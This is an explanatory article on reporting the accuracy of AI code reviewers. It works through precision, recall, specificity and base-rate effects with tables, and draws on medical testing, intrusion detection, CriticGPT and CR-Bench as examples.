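# Base rates, precision and specificity in reporting the accuracy of AI reviewers

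## What does it mean to say that an AI reviewer is accurate?

An AI reviewer, which researchers also call a critic, is a language model, alone or inside a larger tool, that examines a piece of work and reports defects in it. The work may be a mathematical solution or a research paper, but most often it is computer code. Code reviewers usually examine one pull request at a time, which is a set of changes that a programmer or another AI system submits for review before they are merged into the project.

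AI reviewers have spread quickly. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI trained as part of its coding models gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses data from GitHub, a site where programmers host and discuss code. It identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI coding agents from January 2024 to April 2026, and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The number of pull requests in which one AI product reviewed another's code rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) estimates that AI agents wrote about 72% of the review comments on AI-generated pull requests in popular projects.

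An AI reviewer can err by missing a defect or by objecting to sound work. To count these errors, a tester has to know beforehand which items have defects. One way to know is to put faults into some items on purpose, and these faults are called seeded defects. A clean item is one that contains no relevant defect, as far as the labels show. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) built a collection of both kinds of item from three sets of short programming tasks, pairing a correct program with a faulty one for each of more than 700 tasks.

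The qualification "as far as the labels show" matters because labels can be wrong. Medical researchers, who use the same measures for screening tests, compare each test with a trusted verdict, traditionally called the gold standard. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) notes that many now prefer the term "reference standard", because the trusted verdict was sometimes open to doubt. The tester of an AI reviewer must also decide what counts as a relevant defect. CodeRabbit, a widely used review tool, puts headings such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" and "Nitpick" on its comments, and it is not obvious that a correct nitpick should count as a success. Trębacz and colleagues think that pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook may do more harm than good.

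### Four outcomes from one thousand items

Suppose a tester has 1,000 items, 500 defective and 500 clean, so the base rate (or prevalence) of defects is 50%. An AI reviewer either flags each item as defective or passes it. It flags 80% of the defective items (400) and 10% of the clean ones (50), so it passes 100 defective items and 450 clean ones.

| | Defective items | Clean items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
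| Reviewer flags the item | 400 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 450 |
| Reviewer passes the item | 100 (false negatives) | 450 (true negatives) | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means that the reviewer reports a defect, and "true" or "false" whether the verdict is right. A false positive is therefore a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed defect. (The number 450 occurs twice, once as the total of flags and once as the count of clean items that pass. This is a coincidence of the example.)

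The common measures are all ratios of these counts. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) lists most of the formulas and their synonyms. There are many synonyms because medicine, statistics and computer science each coined their own.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | 400 / 500 | 80% | Of the defective items, how many does the reviewer flag? |
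| Specificity | 450 / 500 | 90% | Of the clean items, how many does it pass? |
| False-positive rate | 50 / 500 | 10% | Of the clean items, how many does it wrongly flag? |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | 400 / 450 | 88.9% | Of the flags, how many are right? |
| Negative predictive value | 450 / 550 | 81.8% | Of the passes, how many are right? |
| Accuracy | (400 + 450) / 1,000 | 85% | Of all the verdicts, how many are right? |
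| F1 | 2 × 400 / (2 × 400 + 50 + 100) | 84.2% | How well does the reviewer do on precision and recall together? |

Specificity, in this sense, has nothing to do with how detailed a comment is. It is simply one minus the false-positive rate.

Apart from the false-positive rate, the values in this example all lie between 80% and 90%, but the choice among them matters because they can differ widely in other cases. Trevethan cites a test for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%, and one for carpal tunnel syndrome with a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 98%. A reviewer that flagged every item would be useless despite having a recall of 100%.

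### Who needs which figure

Recall matters most to whoever has to deal with the missed defects, and when developers use an automated checker to train a code-writing model. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker for this kind of training because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no human has to read the alarms.

The false-positive rate matters to people who submit sound work. In the example, the reviewer raises an objection to one clean item in ten, and its author must answer it.

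A developer with a flag on the screen is in a different position. She does not know whether her item is one of the defective ones; that is what she wants to find out. The figure she needs is precision, and here it tells her that the flag is right with a probability of 88.9%. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of showing her a finding as

P(correct) × C<sub>saved</sub> − C<sub>human verification</sub> − P(incorrect) × C<sub>false alarm</sub>

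where the first C is the cost that a correct finding saves and the others are the costs of checking a finding and of being misled by one. Averaged over all the reviewer's findings, P(correct) is its precision. With 400 correct flags to 50 wrong ones, the developer checks nine flags to get eight real defects and one false alarm. The flags are worth her time if eight savings exceed the cost of nine checks plus the damage from one false alarm. OpenAI's team gave up some recall in its deployed reviewer for the sake of this balance, on the ground that developers bypass a noisy tool.

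When the reviewer has raised no objection, the developer needs the negative predictive value instead. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. In the example, 100 of the 550 items that pass (18.2%) are defective, even though the reviewer catches four in five defects.

Medicine uses different measures for different purposes in much the same way. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, sensitivity and specificity are suited to assessing a technology, whereas clinicians and patients need predictive values when they must act on a result. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* likewise recommends sensitivity and specificity for comparing devices and calls predictive values the most useful to patients and clinicians.

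People often confuse recall with precision. Trevethan traces the mistake to what logicians call confusion of the inverse, such as concluding that a four-legged animal is very probably a dog because a dog very probably has four legs. Similarly, "the reviewer flags 80% of defective items" does not mean that a flagged item has an 80% chance of being defective. Recall and precision have the same numerator, the 400 defects that the reviewer catches, but recall divides it by the number of defective items and precision divides it by the number of flagged items.

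### Measures within one group and measures across both

The outcome table has one column for defective items and one for clean items. Recall uses only the defective column, so it would stay the same if the tester deleted all 500 clean items. Specificity and the false-positive rate use only the clean column. Precision, negative predictive value, accuracy and F1 use both columns, so they depend on how many defective and clean items the tester included.

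Albert (2017), in *Biostatistics*, states this as a rule for reading such a table. When the investigators have fixed the size of each group in advance, only percentages within a group apply outside the study. His example is an old blood-sugar test that investigators applied to 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people. It was positive for 56 of the diabetics and 49 of the others. The sensitivity is 56 out of 70, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 49 out of 510, or 9.6%. Albert says a reader cannot divide 56 by the 105 positive results to get the chance that a person with a positive result has diabetes, because the investigators chose the group sizes, which therefore do not reflect the frequency of diabetes in any population.

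Likewise, the precision of 88.9% is correct for this batch of 1,000 items, but it depends on both the reviewer and the batch, and it falls when defects are rarer.

With accuracy the dependence is easy to write down. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, shows that accuracy is an average of recall and specificity in which the weights are the shares of defective and clean items:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%

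F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. Powers describes it more concretely as the number of true positives divided by the ordinary average of the number of flags and the number of defective items, here 400 / ((450 + 500) / 2) = 84.2%. F1 penalises false alarms but does not count the 450 clean items that the reviewer rightly passes, and Powers considers this omission a serious fault.

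F1 also treats precision and recall as equally important. Its generalisation, F-beta, does not:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. In the example F2 is 81.6%, nearer to the recall of 80%, and F0.5 is 87.0%, nearer to the precision of 88.9%. (Anyone copying the formula for F0.5 from Saito and Rehmsmeier should know that it contains a misprint, 1.5 for 1.25. Their worked values use the right number.)

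Powers points out that recall, specificity and prevalence together determine every ratio in the table, so readers can calculate the rest when a publication reports all three. They cannot do this from F1 or accuracy alone, because many pairs of recall and specificity give the same value.

### Which class is "positive"?

The names of the measures are also used inconsistently. "False-positive rate" should mean the share of clean items that the reviewer flags, but some writers use it for the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision. For example, *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) reports an estimated false-positive rate of 22.2%, but this is the share of 360 checked findings from automated scanners that were judged to be mistaken, which means that precision was 77.8%. Calculating the false-positive rate would have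 required counting the clean code that the scanners did not flag.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) already lists "false positives rate" among the names that statisticians give to the expected share of findings that are wrong. "False alarm rate" is even more ambiguous. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found four different definitions in the security literature, one of them a formula for the share of real attacks that a detector misses. In the 1,000-item example, 10% of clean items are flagged and 11.1% of flags are wrong, so a reader could easily mistake one rate for the other without noticing. The safest way to tell them apart is to check whether the denominator is clean items or flags.

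The labels are also easy to misread, because an author can call either defects or correct work the positive class. Powers remarks that there is in principle nothing special about the positive case. Jin and Chen ask a model whether a program meets its requirement and code the answer "yes" as positive, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejects. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) labels the classes the same way and counts a bug that the model overlooked as a false positive.

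The reversal leaves the reviewer's behaviour untouched and changes almost every figure. These are the same 1,000 verdicts under each convention:

| Measure | Defect is positive | Correct work is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| F1 | 84.2% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Only accuracy is the same in both columns, because it counts correct verdicts of both kinds. A reader who mistook the right-hand column for the left would think that the reviewer catches 90% of defects, when it catches 80%, and that it raises false alarms twice as often as it does.

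From here on, a defect is the positive class, even where a source labels its results the other way. A false positive is an alarm on clean work, a false negative is a missed defect, and recall means recall of defects. Jin and Chen's "false-negative rate" is therefore a false-positive rate here. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier study, tested models on correct programs and reported each model's specificity, the share of those programs it accepted, under the name "Requirement-Conformance Recognition Rate".

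## Why does precision fall when defects become rarer?

The 88.9% precision in the 1,000-item example was calculated for a batch in which half the items are defective. A programmer may run the same reviewer on pull requests of which only one in ten, or one in fifty, has a defect. The precision she gets depends on the reviewer's recall r, its false-positive rate f, and the prevalence π of defects.

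Of all the items, a share rπ are defective and receive a flag, and a share f(1 − π) are clean and receive one anyway. Precision is the defective items' part of the total:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting from the probability of some evidence given a hypothesis to the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Here the hypothesis is that the item is defective and the evidence is the flag:

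P(defective | flag) = P(flag | defective) × P(defective) / P(flag)

The vertical bar means "given". P(flag | defective) is recall, P(defective) is prevalence, and P(flag) is the sum in the denominator of the precision formula. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, give the same formula for medical tests, with sensitivity in place of r and one minus specificity in place of f.

### One reviewer at four prevalences

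Suppose the reviewer keeps its recall of 80% and its false-positive rate of 10% wherever it works. Per 1,000 items, it produces these flags:

| Prevalence | Defective items | Clean items | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 400 | 50 | 88.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 80 | 90 | 47.1% |
| 2% | 20 | 980 | 16 | 98 | 14.0% |
| 1% | 10 | 990 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

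The reviewer is equally good in every row. Correct flags fall from 400 to 8 because there are fewer defects to catch, while false alarms roughly double because there are more clean items to object to. In the half-defective batch, a developer checked nine flags to get eight real defects. At a prevalence of 2% she has to check 57 flags to get the same eight. (F1 falls along with precision.)

The calculation is easier in odds, which compare the number of cases for with the number against. A prevalence of 2% means odds of 1 to 49 that an item is defective. A flag multiplies these odds by r/f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

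precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

For this reviewer the ratio is 80/10, or 8. A flag therefore raises the odds of a defect from 1:49 to 8:49, which gives a precision of 8/57, or 14.0%.

The odds form also explains why the decline starts slowly. If prevalence halves from 50% to 25%, precision falls only from 89% to 73%. When defects are already rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so precision falls almost in proportion to prevalence. For example, halving prevalence from 2% to 1% nearly halves precision.

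A flag can be informative even when precision is low. At a prevalence of 2%, a flag raises the probability of a defect sevenfold, to 14%, so a developer with time to inspect only some of the items should start with the flagged ones. According to Altman and Bland, a high likelihood ratio may show that a test is useful, but it does not follow that a positive result is a good sign of disease.

### What false-positive rate would be low enough?

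Someone who wants a particular precision p can solve the formula for f:

f = r × π / (1 − π) × (1 − p) / p

At 2% prevalence and 80% recall, a precision of 50% requires a false-positive rate of 0.8 × 2/98, or about 1.6%. Higher targets are much more demanding. With recall still at 80%, these are the highest false-positive rates that would do:

| Prevalence | For 50% precision | For 80% precision | For 90% precision |
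|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.41% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.20% | 0.09% |

To keep the 88.9% precision it had in the half-defective batch, the reviewer would need to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.2%. This is a 49-fold reduction, equal to the fall in the odds of a defect.

Raising recall cannot improve precision as much as lowering the false-positive rate can. In the odds form, doubling r has the same effect as halving f, but a recall of 80% can rise by at most a quarter. If the reviewer caught every defect and still flagged 10% of clean items, its precision at 2% prevalence would rise from 14% to only 17%. If it kept its recall of 80% and halved its false-positive rate to 5%, precision would reach 25%, and further halvings would increase it more.

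### What is a clean verdict worth?

The same reasoning applies to the items that the reviewer passes. A share (1 − r)π of all items are defective and pass, and a share (1 − f)(1 − π) are clean and pass, so

share of passed items that are defective = (1 − r)π / ((1 − r)π + (1 − f)(1 − π))

This is one minus the negative predictive value. Per 1,000 items:

| Prevalence | Defective items passed | Clean items passed | Share of passed items that are defective |
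|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 450 | 18.2% |
| 10% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 2% | 4 | 882 | 0.45% |
| 1% | 2 | 891 | 0.22% |

Clean verdicts become more reliable as defects become rarer, but this is only partly due to the reviewer's skill. At 2% prevalence, 99.5% of the reviewer's approvals are correct. A program that approved every item without reading it would be right in 98% of its approvals, and so, on average, would one that approved half of the items at random. Even a reviewer that flagged clean items twice as often as defective ones (10% against 5%) would be right in 97.9% of its approvals.

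Altman and Bland suggest judging a test by the difference between the probability of disease before the result and the probability after it. Here the probability that an item is defective falls from 2% before review to 0.45% once the reviewer passes it, a factor of about 4.4, and that reduction is the reviewer's contribution. Even at 0.45%, a reviewer handling 100,000 items a day at this prevalence would pass 400 defective ones, a fifth of all the defects submitted.

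### Base rates in psychology, medicine and computer security

Psychological tests have the same problem. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, held that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. The example reviewer fails this standard when defects are rare. At 2% prevalence, a team that ignores the reviewer and treats all 1,000 items as clean classifies 980 correctly, while a team that accepts every verdict classifies only 898 correctly, made up of the 16 defects the reviewer catches and the 882 clean items it passes.

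A reviewer gets more verdicts right than passing everything would only if its precision is above 50%. Each correct flag adds one right verdict and each false alarm removes one, so correct flags must outnumber false alarms. For this reviewer, they do when prevalence is above 11.1%. But Meehl and Rosen's test is harsh for a code reviewer because it counts all mistakes equally. A team willing to investigate several false alarms to avoid one security hole can reasonably use a reviewer that fails the test.

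In medicine, Altman and Bland illustrated the effect with a study of liver scans in which 75% of the patients had an abnormal liver. Of 263 patients with abnormal scans, 231 had the abnormality, a positive predictive value of 88%. Of 81 patients with normal scans, 54 had normal livers, a negative predictive value of 67% (misprinted as 0.59 in the original). Altman and Bland then calculated that if only 25% of patients had the abnormality, the same scan's positive predictive value would fall to 45% and its negative predictive value would rise to 95%. The scan's likelihood ratio was only 2.41, so most of the original 88% was due to the high prevalence of the abnormality among the patients.

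A year later, *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decision-making* (1995) described this as a general fault of published assessments. Most diseases are rarer among doctors' ordinary patients than among study participants, so the published accuracy and predictive values may differ substantially from those a doctor will get. The article recommended that authors standardise these values to account for prevalence.

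The closest precedent for AI review comes from computer security. An intrusion detection system is software that monitors activity on a computer network and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. As with an AI reviewer, a person has to check the alarms, and nearly all of the material has nothing wrong with it. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limited such systems. He developed the argument in an August 2000 journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

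The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson introduced it with a medical example. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that wrote about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 would belong to an attack. A system that detected every attack and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records would have a precision of 66%. If it detected only 70% of attacks, precision would be 58%. Missing almost a third of the attacks lowers precision by only eight percentage points because precision here depends mainly on the false-alarm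 rate.

In Axelsson's example, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a precision of only about 2%. He grouped each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so this rate meant about 100 false alarms a day and at most two alarms for real attacks. Several published systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement, although the best came close to meeting it. When there was no alarm, there was almost always no attack, whatever the detection rate. He called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

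Axelsson's argument was weaker on how many false alarms people will tolerate. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on research about operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false.

He also acknowledged that his prevalence was a subjective estimate and that his choice of ten records as the unit was somewhat arbitrary. The unit also matters for AI reviewers. If one faulty function makes a whole pull request defective, the share of pull requests that are defective is higher than the share of functions. All three quantities in the formula must refer to the same unit, and a reviewer that writes several comments on one item needs a different formula.

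His central conclusion holds despite these doubts, because it depends on attacks being rare, not on the exact figure. It applies less strongly to code review, where defects are surely more common than 2 in 100,000. At a prevalence of 2% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the example reviewer would have a precision of 94%.

### Do recall and the false-positive rate stay the same?

All of these calculations change π and hold r and f fixed. This is valid if only the mix of defective and clean items changes, because each rate describes only one of the two groups. But a new setting usually has different items as well as a different mix, so r and f may change too. Its defects may be harder to see, or its clean work may look more suspicious.

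Medical researchers call this variation the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, two early theorists of diagnosis, thought that sensitivity and specificity depended on the disease and not on the population. The article gives two reasons why this is wrong: most tests divide people into two classes by traits that vary continuously, and populations differ in factors such as the severity of the disease.

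*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses a simulation to show how this works. Each simulated person has a true value of some trait, such as blood sugar, and has the disease if the value is 7 or more. The test measures the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people whose true value is close to 7. Lowering the average value in the population made the disease rarer. Those who still had it were mostly borderline cases, which the test often missed, while most healthy people were now far below the threshold and easy to classify. Sensitivity therefore fell and specificity rose. Over the range of prevalences simulated, each varied by 30% and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

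Precision can also differ at the same prevalence. In a second simulation, the population consisted of two well-separated groups, so few people were near the threshold. With 20% of people ill, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%, which gives a precision of 96%. In the first simulation, at the same prevalence, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95%, which gives a precision of 81%.

The accuracy of real tests also varies with the people tested. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose likelihood ratio was 3.8 in people with high blood pressure and 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure. If 10% of each group had the disease, a positive result would be right 30% of the time in people with high blood pressure and 65% of the time in those with lower blood pressure. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of these, sensitivity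 or specificity had a statistically significant association with prevalence. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point rise in prevalence.

If AI reviewers followed that medical pattern, the formula would somewhat underestimate their precision on ordinary work. At the low end of the range, specificity would rise by about five percentage points as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, which would cut the example reviewer's false-positive rate from 10% to 5%. If recall stayed at 80%, its precision would then be 25% instead of 14%. But an average over medical tests is weak evidence about language models, and a straight-line projection over 48 percentage points is crude.

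The error can also go the other way, as Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical doctor considering a new test for bacterial infections. One report compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity were both 97%, so 96% of positive results in that study would be right. The doctor knows that only 10% of his own patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, so he applies the formula and expects 78% of positive results to be right. In another report, on the general population, 10% had an infection, and the test had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With these figures, 50% of positive results would be right. Correcting for prevalence removed less than half of the error, because the hospital study had compared people who were clearly ill with people who clearly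 were not.

Something similar happened in the tests of intrusion detectors that Axelsson examined. In an evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency, researchers inserted attacks into simulated network traffic. Detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. False-alarm rates did not rise correspondingly, but Axelsson suspected that this was only because the innocent traffic was of the same kind as before. The tests would therefore not have exposed a detector that had learned too narrow a definition of normal traffic and so raised false alarms on new kinds of harmless traffic.

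Defects in code also vary in how easy they are to detect. A crash on startup is easier to catch than a failure that occurs only when two users save the same file at once. In a mature project, automated tests may already have removed the obvious defects, which would lower both the prevalence and the reviewer's recall. The false-positive rate could fall, because tidy code may contain less to flag, or rise, because an old project may contain odd-looking code that is correct for reasons the reviewer cannot see. Suppose recall drops to 60% at a prevalence of 2%. Precision is then 20% if the false-positive rate falls to 5%, and 7.5% if it rises to 15%.

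## What does a test set made only of defective items leave out?

To predict precision in a new setting, a team needs both a reviewer's recall and its false-positive rate. A test set made only of defective items can measure recall but not the false-positive rate, because it has no clean items for the reviewer to flag by mistake.

We can compare the example reviewer from the previous sections with one that flags 80% of all items at random and one that flags everything.

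| Reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reviewer | 80% | 10% | 14.0% |
| Flags 80% of items at random | 80% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |

On an all-defective test set, the first two reviewers would tie and the third would score highest. Precision calculated on the same set would not distinguish the three. When every item is defective, π is 1, the term f(1 − π) in the precision formula is zero, and any reviewer that flags anything has a precision of 100%.

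Many testers therefore require the reviewer to name the known defect, and they measure precision as the share of its comments that are right. The reviewer then gets no credit for flagging items blindly, although it can still improve its chances by listing more possible problems. But its wrong comments on defective items are of little help in predicting what it would write on clean ones. Suppose two reviewers each make one right and one wrong comment on every defective item. The first makes no comments on clean items, and the second makes two wrong comments on each. Both have a precision of 50% on an all-defective set. On 1,000 items of which 20 are defective, the first still has a precision of 50%, while the second makes 20 right comments and 1,980 wrong ones, a precision of 1%.

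AI reviewers do reject correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of language models on code that describes hardware circuits, found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It recommends measuring false rejection, as the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable. Jin and Chen found that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct programs. On a test set of only faulty programs, such a prompt could look like an improvement. Trębacz and colleagues had people rate comments on recent changes to open-source projects. GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, made many high-impact comments but also many false alarms, which recall would not have counted.

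### CriticGPT's two sets of known bugs

CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in June 2024, is an early example of a critic tested mainly on known bugs. It was a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI built it to help the contractors who rate answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. Errors become harder for these raters to see as the answers improve.

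*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports results on two main test sets of Python code written by ChatGPT. For "Human Inserted Bugs", contractors added subtle faults to the code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They had access to a critic, and OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. "Human Detected Bugs" consisted of answers that an earlier rater had given a low score, pointing out a clear fault. These bugs were more natural than the inserted ones, but people had already found them, and they were less severe and easier for people to find. Neither set contained clean code, as far as the labels show.

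Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code at a time, with the known bug described to them and the critiques' origin hidden. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the known bug? McAleese and colleagues call this critique-bug inclusion.
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem? This is the measure of comprehensiveness.
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
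- Did it contain at least one fake problem, which the paper also calls a hallucinated bug?

McAleese and colleagues liken the first two measures to recall. The other two are closer to precision, but they count critiques rather than individual comments, so a critique with one invented bug among five comments fails in the same way as one with five invented bugs. Because the code always had a real bug, neither of these two measures shows how often CriticGPT would invent a bug in code that had none.

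CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. On the detected bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. It produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT but many more than people did. McAleese and colleagues concede that the absolute rate was "still quite high". Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than unaided contractors, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone.

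The more claims a critique made, the likelier it was to include the known bug. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. To control this, OpenAI generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picked the one with the highest total of two terms:

score from the reward model + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

The reward model was a second model trained to predict the contractors' ratings. Raising the length modifier favoured critiques that commented on more passages. Across four settings of the modifier, measured on the detected bugs, critiques became more comprehensive but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques with a better trade-off between comprehensiveness and these errors than CriticGPT achieved alone.

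This plot resembles a precision-recall curve, but both of its axes show how often raters preferred one critique to another. It shows that one setting is cleaner than another, but not what share of the claims is correct at either. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each.

One experiment by McAleese and colleagues did include correct code. They paired passing and failing solutions to hard programming problems and asked contractors to pick the correct one within 20 minutes, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help significantly, probably because the critic could not spot such difficult bugs, according to the researchers. The result is therefore poor evidence about false alarms, and it came from an early critic without the search procedure. Still,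 success on known bugs did not carry over to telling correct code from incorrect code.

### Answers that a person had rated "flawless"

OpenAI spent less than a paragraph on the study that comes closest to measuring CriticGPT's precision on ordinary material. It ran a version of CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of the answers that a first had called flawless.

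The two percentages have different denominators. The 24% is a share of the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. The 6% is a share of "flawless" answers given to a second person, with no selection by CriticGPT. The 24% therefore doesn't mean that CriticGPT found serious problems in 24% of all "flawless" answers. Calculating that share would also require knowing how often CriticGPT reported a problem, which McAleese and colleagues do not give.

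The 24% is still close to a precision at low prevalence, because it is a share of flags raised on answers in which serious problems were uncommon. About one flag in four led to a confirmed serious problem, while an unaided second look at the same material found a serious problem in about one answer in seventeen.

If 6% were the true prevalence, a flag would have raised the odds of a serious problem from 6:94 to 24:76, a likelihood ratio of about 4.9, compared with 8 for the example reviewer. But the second contractor may have missed problems too, and if the true prevalence was 12%, the ratio falls to 2.3. If CriticGPT had reported a problem in every answer, the ratio would be 1, and the 24% would be the share of answers in which people accept a serious fault once a critique has suggested it. Answers whose critiques scored well with the reward model were more likely to have a real problem,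 which is a small sign that CriticGPT did distinguish flawed answers from sound ones.

Some of the confirmations may also be wrong. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem, which would make 24% too high. But some of the remaining 76% may have been correct about minor faults, so they should not all be called false alarms.

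CriticGPT is now a historical case. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that it was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

### CR-Bench and its second version

Newer test sets use whole pull requests but often keep the same design. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects with the changes that fixed them. They traced the lines each fix removed back to the pull request that had introduced them. They discarded bugs that did not lead to exactly one pull request, and used a language model to discard those a careful reviewer could not have prevented. This left 584 pull requests, each with one known defect, of which 174 form a verified subset.

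The first version, from March 2026, tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini on the verified subset. Each model reviewed the code either in a single pass or with Reflexion, a method in which it criticises and revises its own review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted every comment into one of three classes: a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. With H hits, S valid suggestions and N noisy comments, the measures were

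recall = H / number of known bugs

precision = H / (H + S + N)

usefulness rate = (H + S) / (H + S + N)

signal-to-noise ratio = (H + S) / N

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) dropped precision and the signal-to-noise ratio. It kept the usefulness rate and replaced recall with a "known-defect detection rate", the share of pull requests in which at least one comment identifies the known defect. It also added two open-weight models and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, and averaged the verdicts of three judges.

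| System | Recall (first version) | Precision (first) | Usefulness (first) | Signal-to-noise (first) | Detection (second version) | Usefulness (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 | 33.7% | 72.6% |
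| Gemini Code Assist | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Pereira and colleagues do not say why they changed measures, but one possible reason is that a correct report of an unlisted bug lowered precision as much as a hallucination did. In the first version, GPT-5.2 caught 47 of the 174 known defects in a single pass, with a precision of 3.56%. Assuming one hit for each defect caught, it must have written about 1,320 comments, or between seven and eight per pull request. Each pull request had only one listed defect, so with that many comments precision could not have exceeded about 13% even if the model had caught them all. The first version already conceded that its list of issues might be incomplete. The second stresses that a pull request may contain other defects and counts correct reports of them as valid suggestions. "Known-defect detection rate" is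 also a more accurate name than "recall" for a measure that covers one defect per pull request.

Losing the signal-to-noise ratio matters less, because the ratio is only the usefulness rate expressed as odds. For example, if 83.63% of comments are useful and 16.37% are noise, the ratio is 5.11.

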